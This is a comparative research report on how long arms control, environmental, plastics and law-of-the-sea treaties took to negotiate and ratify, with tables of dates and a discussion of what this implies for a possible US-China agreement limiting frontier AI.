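Several of the countries that matter most to the landmine problem have never joined the mine ban. In 1997 the Arms Control Association estimated that the likely non-signatories accounted for half or more of the world's past activity with anti-personnel mines. Twenty-nine years later, the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have still joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster convention. The gap is widest for the nuclear ban. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* page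 lists 74 parties, which include none of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons.

The bans do change what their members do. France and Britain, both major military powers, belong to the mine and cluster conventions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *10 years of CCM* (2020) reports that 36 of the 41 members with stockpiles had finished destroying them. This was real disarmament, but by the countries most willing to disarm. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the mine ban.

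Supporters of these bans can reasonably reply that waiting might have produced nothing. In 1997 the alternative forum for landmines was the Conference on Disarmament, which needed consensus and included most of the likely non-signatories. The Arms Control Association thought the Conference was unlikely to finish an agreement soon, and it has never produced one. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, hoped in 1997 that Russia, China, India and Pakistan would at least have to discuss mines at meetings of the weaker treaty on mine use, which they were expected to belong to. They did discuss mines there, but did not give them up. So the choice was probably between a ban with limited membership and no ban.

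The Mine Ban Convention has also begun to lose members. The Dutch government's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* database records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026, and Poland, which had taken 15 years to ratify, in February 2026. Each withdrawal took effect six months after the government gave notice. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The depositary counted 166 parties before the withdrawals took effect. After the five withdrawals and the addition of Lebanon, there are 162.

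Treaties that include the major powers also lose members (North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT), but a ban without them is especially vulnerable to withdrawals when one of the outsiders goes to war. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from the cluster convention. In its declaration, reproduced on the Dutch government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* page, Lithuania said it had signed in 2008 hoping that the other states in its region would join too. Instead, Russia invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely there.

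## How long did US–Soviet and US–Russian arms talks take?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, held seven sets of talks that each produced a major nuclear arms agreement. The median time from the first formal session to signature was two and a half years. Two of the seven agreements never entered into force.

Neither government could go ahead without the other in these talks, whereas the supporters of the mine ban went ahead without the United States. Most of the dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue for members of the US Congress. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. Strategic weapons are the long-range missiles and bombers that the two countries could use to hit each other's territory. The entry lag is in brackets.

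| Treaty | Main limit | Talks begin | Signed | Negotiation time | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Freeze on missile launchers; cap on missile defences | 17 November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | 3 October 1972 (4 months) |
| SALT II | Equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers | November 1972 | 18 June 1979 | 6 years 7 months | Never |
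| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 30 November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 6 years | 1 June 1988 (6 months) |
| START I | 6,000 warheads each | 29 June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 9 years 1 month | 5 December 1994 (3 years 4 months) |
| START II | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each | Early 1992 | 3 January 1993 | About 11 months | Never |
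| Moscow Treaty | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads each | November 2001 | 24 May 2002 | 6 months | 1 June 2003 (1 year) |
| New START | 1,550 deployed warheads each | 19 May 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 11 months | 5 February 2011 (10 months) |

The seven negotiations took 30, 79, 72, 109, 11, 6 and 11 months. The mean is 45 months, or 3.8 years, and the median is 30 months. Two of the seven agreements, or 29 per cent, never entered into force. With so few cases, a single one can change the median considerably. Without the Moscow Treaty, which had a single limit and no inspections, the median would be 51 months.

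The length of these talks also depends on the starting date used. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* dates the first American proposal for talks to December 1966. The Soviet Union did not commit to talks until 1968, and its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed their start. Counted from the proposal, SALT I took 5 years and 5 months. New START took almost four years measured from mid-2006, when the two governments began discussing what should follow START I.

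The eight multilateral weapons treaties took a median of about 20 months from the start of formal talks, so the two-party talks were not quicker. Much of the difference between the two groups comes from the three recent bans.

### Counting the walkout of 1983

In 1979 NATO offered the Soviet Union talks on intermediate-range missiles and, to press it to negotiate, scheduled the deployment of new American missiles in Europe. The first ones arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called further participation "impossible", according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. The START talks stopped the following month, and both sets of talks resumed in March 1985.

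The table treats each of these as a single negotiation. Excluding the 15 or 16 months without talks lowers the overall mean to 3.4 years, which matches the average used in one AI forecast.

The INF and START talks can also each be counted as two negotiations. On that count, the first INF talks failed after 24 months and the second succeeded after 33, while the first START talks failed after 17 months and the second succeeded after 77. The mean for talks that produced a treaty falls to 35 months, or 2.9 years, and the median stays at 30 months. But four of the nine sets of talks did not lead to a treaty in force, so the failure rate rises from 29 to 44 per cent. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed a framework for a START III treaty in 1997, but the talks ended without a text. Including them raises the failure rate to five out of ten.

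The single count is better for estimating how long a treaty will take once talks open. The INF treaty took six years from the opening of talks in 1981, including the break after the walkout. The double count is better for judging whether a particular set of talks will succeed. It would be a mistake to combine the shorter durations from the double count with the lower failure rate from the single count.

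### What made the talks long or short

Much of the work in the 1970s was comparing unlike forces. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Congress disliked the gap and required equal limits in future agreements. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side. The two countries signed SALT II four and a half years later.

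The history of SALT II published by the Federation of American Scientists gives two main reasons for the delay. The sides could not agree whether to count American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. Then in March 1977 the new president, Carter, proposed much deeper cuts, which the Soviet Union rejected as inconsistent with Vladivostok. The signed treaty kept the 2,400 ceiling, with a later reduction to 2,250, and put the limits on cruise missiles in a short-term protocol.

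A new leader could also speed things up. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, just as the talks resumed. In October 1986 he agreed to include Soviet missiles in Asia, and in June 1987 his government proposed a worldwide ban close to what the United States had wanted from the start. He also accepted American inspectors. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, so they had spent most of the six years waiting for the Soviet government to change its position.

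Verification took a long time to negotiate when the methods had to be invented. The SALT agreements relied on satellites and other means that each country could use without entering the other's territory. The INF Treaty introduced on-site inspections, and START I added detailed data exchanges and a longer list of inspections. The three quickest treaties avoided most of this work. START II used the START I system, the Moscow Treaty had no verification, and New START reused much of START I in a simpler form, including its database, notifications and many of its definitions.

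All three also came after the Cold War, so it is hard to separate the effect of the old text from that of better relations. Still, the nine years spent on START I clearly helped make New START possible in 11 months. Using New START as a guide to a first treaty on a new subject assumes that a similar text already exists. New START's negotiators also had a deadline, the expiry of START I on 5 December 2009, which they missed by four months.

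Events after signature decided which treaties became law. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I, leaving weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia, and Ukraine's parliament did not take the last step until November 1994. Russia's parliament attached conditions to START II that depended on the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on SALT II. Both governments still said they would keep to the treaty, and Reagan did not abandon that policy until May 1986. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a smaller agreement, was signed in July 1974 and entered into force in December 1990, a far longer lag than any in the table.

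### Quicker agreements on smaller risks

The two governments could move much faster when neither had to give up weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The United States proposed a direct communications link in December 1962, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

The Incidents at Sea agreement required US and Soviet warships to keep clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks. The United States suggested talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted more than two years later. Talks opened in October 1971, and the two countries signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, one day before SALT I. It took effect on signature, without a vote in the US Senate.

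Agreements like these can also outlast the larger treaties. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, both governments said they would keep notifying each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

### Are these talks a good guide to the United States and China?

Like the United States and the Soviet Union, the United States and China are rivals who distrust each other, and a limit on advanced AI would mean little unless both joined. Both governments regard the technology as decisive for their security, so each would want proof that the other was complying. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses START and the ABM Treaty among his precedents for how such an agreement might end. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for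 each state. If the US–Soviet comparison holds, the best starting estimate for an AI treaty is about two and a half to four years from the first formal session.

One objection is that AI is the wrong kind of thing for arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes it as a general-purpose capability whose inputs are computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and says negotiators never designed arms control to handle competition over these inputs. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for advanced AI.

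Governments could try to limit an input they can count, such as the computing power used to train a model. Finke assumes a cap of this kind, though he expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under it. SALT I had much the same weakness, because it froze the number of launchers while the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* estimates that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. The median negotiation in the table lasted at least two and a half times as long as that lead, so the two sides' opening positions could be out of date well before the talks ended.

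### The argument that limits need parity

Chris McGuire, who wrote that article, worked on Russian arms control and later on Chinese AI policy in the US government. He argues that rivals have limited a strategic technology only when they were roughly equal overall, or when one had concluded that it could not win. SALT II, START I and New START set equal caps. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States but did not restrict the American lead in warheads.

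McGuire's main example of an unequal bargain is the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty did not cover the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the United States was ahead. McGuire thinks the Soviet Union accepted these terms because Gorbachev had decided his country could not afford the arms race. China has not reached the same conclusion about AI, so McGuire thinks an agreement is extremely unlikely until Washington convinces Beijing that China cannot catch up.

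The start of SALT fits his argument well. The Soviet Union had around 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles when the talks began, and the United States had 1,054, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Soviet government had put off the talks while it was further behind.

The 1963 hotline agreement and partial test ban fit less well, because the United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. McGuire answers that both countries had already done many tests and that the ban restricted them equally. But the Soviet Union may have accepted the ban because it could keep testing underground and enlarging its arsenal. If so, a trailing country can sign early as long as the agreement leaves it free to catch up. Rules on testing or containing dangerous models might meet that condition, but a cap on training set while the United States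 leads probably would not.

"Overall parity" is also a loose term. If more warheads on one side can offset more launchers on the other, and a country that has given up the race counts as an exception, the rule can be made to fit almost any treaty afterwards. All the cases also come from one pair of countries. The naval treaty of 1922 offers a check from outside that pair, though it had five members rather than two. After less than three months of talks, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain, in return for a promise not to fortify certain Pacific bases. So a weaker power can accept an unequal cap while it is still competing, but it may not accept it for long. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

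Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not settle for permanent second place, but they think a threat to throttle trade could bring both sides to a deal. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* points out that restraint can itself improve relations between rivals, so governments need not wait for good relations first.

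The parity argument mainly affects forecasts of when talks would begin. If McGuire is right, the two or more years in the table would follow a wait of unknown length.

### What the United States and China have agreed before

The two countries have a record of their own, and it consists mostly of promises to communicate:

- **July 1985:** an agreement on civil nuclear trade. It entered into force that December, but the United States did not allow exports under it until 1998, because of worries that China was helping other countries' nuclear programmes.
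- **January 1998:** an agreement to hold regular talks between defence officials on safety at sea.
- **June 1998:** a statement that neither would aim its strategic nuclear weapons at the other.
- **February 2008:** an agreement on a telephone line between the two defence ministries.
- **November 2014:** two non-binding memoranda, on announcing major military activities and on safe behaviour when ships meet. Xi Jinping had proposed such measures in June 2013, 17 months earlier.
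- **September 2015:** a pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking.
- **November 2024:** a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these limits the number or power of any weapon. Washington and Moscow reached SALT I nine years after setting up the hotline, whereas nearly 29 years have passed since the maritime agreement of 1998. In August 2022, China cancelled talks under the maritime agreement after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. It resumed them in 2024.

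The United States and China have hardly begun to negotiate nuclear limits. In November 2023 they held their first official talks on nuclear arms control since the Obama administration. The following June an American official said that China had shown no interest in the proposals and had refused another meeting. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) had explained that Washington would not accept equal limits and Beijing would not accept unequal ones, because China had perhaps 300 operational warheads and the United States about 3,800. The gap is narrowing, and Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Talks on AI may proceed separately, since AI was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

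### US–Russian limits in December 2026

None of the seven agreements is in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last of the seven, expired on 5 February 2026.

Russia stopped taking part in New START's inspections and data exchanges three years before the treaty expired, but promised to respect its numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to those limits after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026), the United States had not responded when the treaty expired. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that includes China.

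On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the United States is still not negotiating with either Russia or China. The three countries have held a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France for more than 15 years, and it has not produced a limit on any weapon.

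## How long have environmental treaties taken?

Environmental treaties are easier to date than weapons treaties, because most began with a formal decision by a UN body or treaty conference to open negotiations. For the nine treaties in the table, the median time from that decision to adoption was three years and five months. The treaties then took a median of three years to enter into force.

The entry lag is measured from adoption, because states don't sign amendments like Kigali and several of the other treaties opened for signature only months after adoption. Counting from the opening for signature would shorten Kyoto's lag to just under seven years and Paris's to about six months. The figures in brackets are the negotiation time, followed by the entry lag.

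| Treaty | Decision to negotiate | Adopted | Ratification threshold | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone layer) | May 1981 | 22 March 1985 (3 years 10 months) | 20 | 22 September 1988 (3 years 6 months) |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting chemicals) | March 1985 | 16 September 1987 (2 years 6 months) | 11, with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986 | 1 January 1989 (1 year 3 months) |
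| UN climate convention | December 1990 | 9 May 1992 (1 year 5 months) | 50 | 21 March 1994 (1 year 10 months) |
| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | April 1995 | 11 December 1997 (2 years 8 months) | 55, with 55 per cent of industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 16 February 2005 (7 years 2 months) |
| Stockholm Convention (long-lasting toxic chemicals) | February 1997 | 22 May 2001 (4 years 3 months) | 50 | 17 May 2004 (3 years) |
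| Hong Kong Convention (ship recycling) | December 2005 | 15 May 2009 (3 years 5 months) | 15, with 40 per cent of world merchant tonnage and a minimum recycling capacity | 26 June 2025 (16 years 1 month) |
| Minamata Convention (mercury) | February 2009 | 10 October 2013 (4 years 8 months) | 50 | 16 August 2017 (3 years 10 months) |
| Paris Agreement (greenhouse gases) | December 2011 | 12 December 2015 (4 years) | 55, with 55 per cent of world greenhouse gas emissions | 4 November 2016 (11 months) |
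| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol (coolants) | November 2015 | 15 October 2016 (11 months) | 20 | 1 January 2019 (2 years 3 months) |

The mean entry lag is four years and five months, or about three years without the Hong Kong Convention. The median time from the decision to negotiate to entry into force is a little over seven years.

Most of these treaties now include nearly every country. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 194 parties to the Paris Agreement, 186 to the Stockholm Convention and 173 to the Kigali Amendment. No weapons ban made without the major military powers has close to as many parties as the Paris Agreement or the Stockholm Convention.

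### The framework-and-protocol method

Three of the nine treaties deal with ozone and three with climate. Both families began with a framework convention, a general treaty that sets shared aims and creates institutions but leaves most of the concrete duties to later treaties, usually called protocols. The ozone treaties are the standard example. They went through four steps:

1. Governments agreed on general duties. The Vienna Convention obliges its members to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, cooperate on research and exchange data. It does not limit any chemical, so governments could join at almost no cost to their industries.
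2. The convention created a permanent forum. Its members meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties, with a secretariat, and can adopt protocols. Only members of the convention can join a protocol.
3. Governments negotiated a protocol with numbers in it. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years.
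4. Members tightened the protocol as the science and the available substitutes improved. They can speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list by an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new ratification. New chemicals require an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

The fourth step saves the most time. In 1990 members used an adjustment to replace the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Amendments are slower. The United Nations' record *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that the Copenhagen amendment took about a year and a half to enter into force, from its adoption in November 1992 to June 1994.

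The Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. These coolants had replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. The 11 months in the table start in November 2015, when the parties decided to work towards an amendment. Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed one in 2009, but several large developing countries resisted it for years. Counted from the 2009 proposal, the amendment took more than seven years.

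### Why the ozone protocol came so soon

The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention by only two and a half years, mainly because negotiators had started writing it before they finished the convention. The 36 states that met in Vienna in March 1985 already had a report on a draft protocol on CFCs, but they could not complete the protocol. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, as some of them had done at home, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it had adopted itself.

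The delegates adopted the convention anyway and agreed to keep negotiating a protocol. Their resolution, printed in the UN Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), asked the programme's head to convene a working group on the protocol, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and authorised a conference to adopt the protocol "if possible in 1987". This work was to proceed without waiting for the convention to enter into force. Negotiators adopted the protocol a year before the convention did so.

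New science also helped. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) credits the warning in the 1970s that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and the British report in May 1985 of a seasonal hole in it over Antarctica, with moving governments to act. The British report came out two months after the Vienna conference, so it can only have influenced the Montreal Protocol, not the convention. Scientists had still not settled what caused the hole when the Montreal conference met, and much of the strongest evidence against CFCs arrived afterwards.

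Economic conditions were also unusually favourable. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and in 1986 the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits. The United States, a leading producer, was among the governments pushing hardest for cuts. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

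The drafters of the Montreal Protocol gave governments a target date of 1 January 1989, when it would enter into force if enough states had ratified. The United Kingdom deposited its ratification on 16 December 1988, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and the protocol took effect as planned.

The Montreal Protocol took more than six years from 1981, when UNEP opened the ozone talks, even with the advantages of few producers and available substitutes. The two and a half years would therefore be a misleading estimate of the time needed for a treaty with real limits.

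### The climate sequence

Climate negotiators copied the ozone method of agreeing a framework convention first and a protocol later. They wrote the convention faster than the ozone negotiators had, in 17 months, with the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro as a deadline. The convention's members decided to negotiate binding cuts only at their first meeting, in Berlin, a year after the convention entered into force in March 1994. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, more than five and a half years after the convention was adopted.

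The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years after its adoption to enter into force. At least 55 parties to the convention had to ratify it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The emissions condition ensured that ratifying industrial countries would not have to cut emissions while most of their competitors did nothing. It also allowed a few large emitters to block the treaty.

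The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for about 17 per cent. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 64 per cent, or only 47 per cent without Russia, so the protocol could not enter into force unless Russia ratified. The Russian government became more positive about the protocol after the European Union agreed terms in May 2004 for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later.

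The emissions condition accounts for only about two and a half years of the delay. Iceland became the 55th party on 23 May 2002, so with a threshold of 55 parties and no emissions condition, the protocol would have entered into force that August, still more than four and a half years after its adoption.

Most of the earlier delay came from unfinished rules. The text adopted in Kyoto left open how countries would trade emission allowances and how forests would count, and negotiators settled both only in November 2001. The United Nations record of the protocol shows that about 40 countries had ratified by then, but Romania was the only one whose emissions counted towards the 55 per cent. The European Union and its member states ratified together the following May. Leaving hard questions for later can therefore shorten the negotiations and lengthen the entry lag. The NPT's drafters also postponed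 the details of inspection, but the superpowers ratified without waiting for them.

The delay in bringing the Kyoto Protocol into force mattered less than it might have, because the protocol's limits applied to emissions from 2008 to 2012. It mattered more that the United States, which signed in 1998, never ratified. Canada ratified but later withdrew.

### Why Paris was so much quicker

The Paris Agreement met its conditions for entry into force within ten months of its adoption, although its threshold looks almost the same as Kyoto's. The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016), dates this to 5 October 2016, and the agreement entered into force 30 days later.

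The Paris Agreement's emissions condition was less of an obstacle because it counted emissions from all countries. China had about 20 per cent of the total and the United States about 18 per cent, so neither could have blocked the agreement alone. Both also wanted it, and they joined together in September 2016.

Governments wanted the Paris Agreement partly because it required less of them than the Kyoto Protocol. Under Kyoto, industrial countries had negotiated, legally binding targets. Under Paris, each government chooses its own target and must report on it, but has no legal duty to reach it. The lack of binding targets also let President Obama join without asking the Senate, where he would have lost. On the last day in Paris, the American delegation objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, and the final text says "should".

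Governments also hurried because Donald Trump might win the American election of 8 November 2016. The Paris Agreement took effect four days before the vote. A member cannot give notice to leave in the first three years, so early entry into force delayed an American withdrawal until November 2020. The United States rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* page lists 194 of the convention's 198 parties as members.

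The Paris Agreement took four years to negotiate, or eight if the count includes an earlier failed attempt. In Bali in December 2007, governments set themselves a deadline of December 2009 for a new climate agreement. The 2009 Copenhagen conference ended with a political accord instead of a treaty, and governments adopted a new mandate in 2011.

### Thresholds that depend on a share

A treaty that needs ratification by countries with a set share of emissions, trade or shipping can enter into force quickly if those countries want it. The Montreal Protocol required states with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, but the largest consumers had written the treaty, and it entered into force in 15 months, much faster than Kyoto.

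The Hong Kong Convention sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships, most of which happens on beaches and in yards in South Asia. Its conditions for entry into force were especially hard to meet. Fifteen states had to join, with at least 40 per cent of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage between them. Their combined recycling volume, measured by the best year in the previous ten, also had to equal at least 3 per cent of their combined fleets.

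The condition on recycling capacity became harder to meet as more shipping nations joined. If the members' fleets total 400 million tons, they need 12 million tons of recycling capacity. If another state with 200 million tons of ships and no yards joins, they need 18 million. The treaty therefore could not enter into force without some of the few countries that break up most ships, and those countries would have to pay for better yards. India joined in 2019. Bangladesh and Liberia, which has one of the largest fleets, met the remaining requirements in June 2023. The convention then required a further two-year wait before it entered into force.

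The Stockholm and Minamata conventions each needed 50 ratifications, from any states, and took between three and four years to enter into force. Entry into force is easier to predict with a simple count, but the treaty can take effect without the countries that cause most of the harm.

### What 61 European treaties show

Nine famous treaties are a small and selective sample. Korula's *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (1992), written for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), covers 61 multilateral environmental treaties from a UNEP register. All were adopted after 1972, had entered into force by 1992 and had at least one European party. Korula followed 31 European parties, counting the European Community as one.

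Korula counted the years from each treaty's adoption to its entry into force for each country that joined, then averaged the figures by country. If a treaty was adopted in 1980 and entered into force in 1983, but Portugal joined in 1988, Portugal's figure would be eight years. The average for all 31 was 4.2 years, and the parties' averages ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 years.

The Nordic countries averaged 3.5 years, compared with 4.3 for the rest of Europe, a statistically significant difference. Eastern and Western Europe did not differ significantly. Korula had expected the communist governments to be faster because their parliaments approved whatever the leadership wanted, and suggested that competing interests inside the bureaucracy may have slowed them. Treaties on the atmosphere were the quickest, at 2.5 years, and those on river and sea pollution were the slowest, at 5.2.

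The atmospheric figure is probably too low because several of the treaties behind it were new when the data ended. For the 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the study counts only countries that joined within about two years. The same cutoff affects the overall average, as does the choice of treaties. Korula left out the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it was not yet in force after ten years, and treaties that a country never joined do not count in its average.

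The 4.2-year figure overstates how long the treaties took to enter into force, because it includes countries that joined long afterwards. It is best read as the average time a European government took to be bound by a treaty it eventually joined. Korula also cites an earlier IIASA study by Bertram Spector, who found an average of 5.8 years for 33 global environmental agreements spread over seven decades. That sample, too, included only agreements already in force.

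Korula's paper also describes how governments began carrying out agreements before they entered into force. The states that signed the 1979 convention on air pollution crossing European borders decided to apply it provisionally, and its interim governing body met every year until the convention entered into force in 1983. When they added a protocol in 1984 to pay for a monitoring network, they agreed to contribute voluntarily until the protocol was in force. Their contributions came to 3.4 million dollars and kept the network running until 1988.

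### The plastics talks

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, to which every UN member state belongs, decided to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution and asked for a text by the end of 2024. By December 2026 the talks had lasted four years and nine months without producing one, longer than the negotiations on any of the nine treaties in the table.

Negotiators of the plastics treaty have missed two deadlines. The fifth session, in Busan, South Korea, was meant to be the last but adjourned without a treaty in December 2024. A further session in Geneva in August 2025 ran past its closing day and also ended without a treaty. The next meeting, in February 2026, did little more than elect a new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano. Heads of delegation met informally in Nairobi from 30 June, as Jennifer D. (2026) reported in *Traité plastique*. The next round of formal negotiations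 is due there in March 2027.

The main dispute is over plastic production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address its growth, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report of 5 December 2026. The European Union says it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, and the United States prefers measures on waste management and reuse.

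The original mandate calls for an approach covering the full life cycle of plastic, and supporters of production limits argue that this includes production. Opponents reply that the goal agreed in the mandate is to end pollution, and that governments can do this by managing waste.

The consensus rule turns this disagreement into a deadlock. The draft rules of procedure would allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if all efforts at consensus failed, but governments have never formally adopted them. At the 2023 session in Paris, delegates spent much of the first days arguing about this clause and ended by recording that they disagreed. Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India were among those against voting. Since then the talks have proceeded by consensus, and Cordano told the Associated Press that everybody must be able to accept the treaty.

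Cordano's proposed compromise has moved towards the opponents of limits. SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026) reports that campaigners complained in August 2026 that the first version of his "aid to negotiations", an informal text for delegates to work from, weakened key measures. The revised version, published around the start of December, has a new article on the treaty's scope. It offers delegates wording that would exclude the production of new plastic, or the level of production, and says the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Cordano says that plastic products do not count as derivatives. A campaigner at the Environmental Investigation Agency said the text read like an American and Saudi wish list, while the American plastics industry called it a positive step.

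A framework convention could let governments agree on waste now and leave production to a later protocol, as the Vienna delegates did with CFCs. This would probably suit opponents of limits, who could then refuse the protocol. It would suit supporters only if the convention kept production within its scope. Cordano's optional wording would exclude production, but the Vienna Convention named the control of harmful activities as a purpose of future protocols. The ozone talks also differed in that the United States wanted limits on its own industry.

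The countries that favour limits could also leave the UN talks and write their own treaty, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. They would then cap their own production while other countries could still make more plastic and sell it to them. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by restricting trade with non-members, but a similar rule for plastic would cover a far larger share of world trade.

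Cordano, who chairs the plastic treaty talks, thinks a deal is possible in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). A chair has good reason to sound hopeful, and countries' positions on plastic production had not come visibly closer by December. If a deal is reached then, the negotiations will have taken five years, and the treaty would enter into force in 2030 if it took the median time of the nine treaties.

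## How long have law of the sea treaties taken?

States took far longer to negotiate their two largest treaties on the oceans than they took to negotiate any of the nine environmental treaties. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets the basic rules for using the sea, took 11 years and 4 months from the General Assembly's decision to hold a conference to the adoption of a text. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters outside any country's control, took eight years from the decision to negotiate it to its adoption. The slowest environmental negotiation took 4 years and 8 months.

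| Treaty | Starting event | Date | To adoption | To entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Law of the Sea (adopted 30 April 1982) | Malta's proposal on the seabed | November 1967 | 14 years 6 months | 27 years |
| | Decision to hold a conference | December 1970 | 11 years 4 months | 23 years 11 months |
| | First session | December 1973 | 8 years 5 months | 20 years 11 months |
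| Agreement on seabed mining (adopted 28 July 1994) | Informal consultations | July 1990 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Fish Stocks Agreement (adopted 4 August 1995) | Decision to hold a conference | December 1992 | 2 years 7 months | 9 years |
| High Seas Treaty (adopted 19 June 2023) | UN working group | November 2004 | 18 years 7 months | 21 years 2 months |
| | Decision to negotiate a binding treaty | June 2015 | 8 years | 10 years 7 months |
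| | Preparatory committee first meets | March 2016 | 7 years 3 months | 9 years 10 months |
| | Decision to hold a conference | December 2017 | 5 years 6 months | 8 years 1 month |
| | First conference session | September 2018 | 4 years 9 months | 7 years 4 months |

### The Third UN Conference

In November 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that countries treat the minerals of the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. He was thinking mainly of nodules, lumps of metal ore that lie on the ocean floor. The General Assembly set up a committee on the subject that December.

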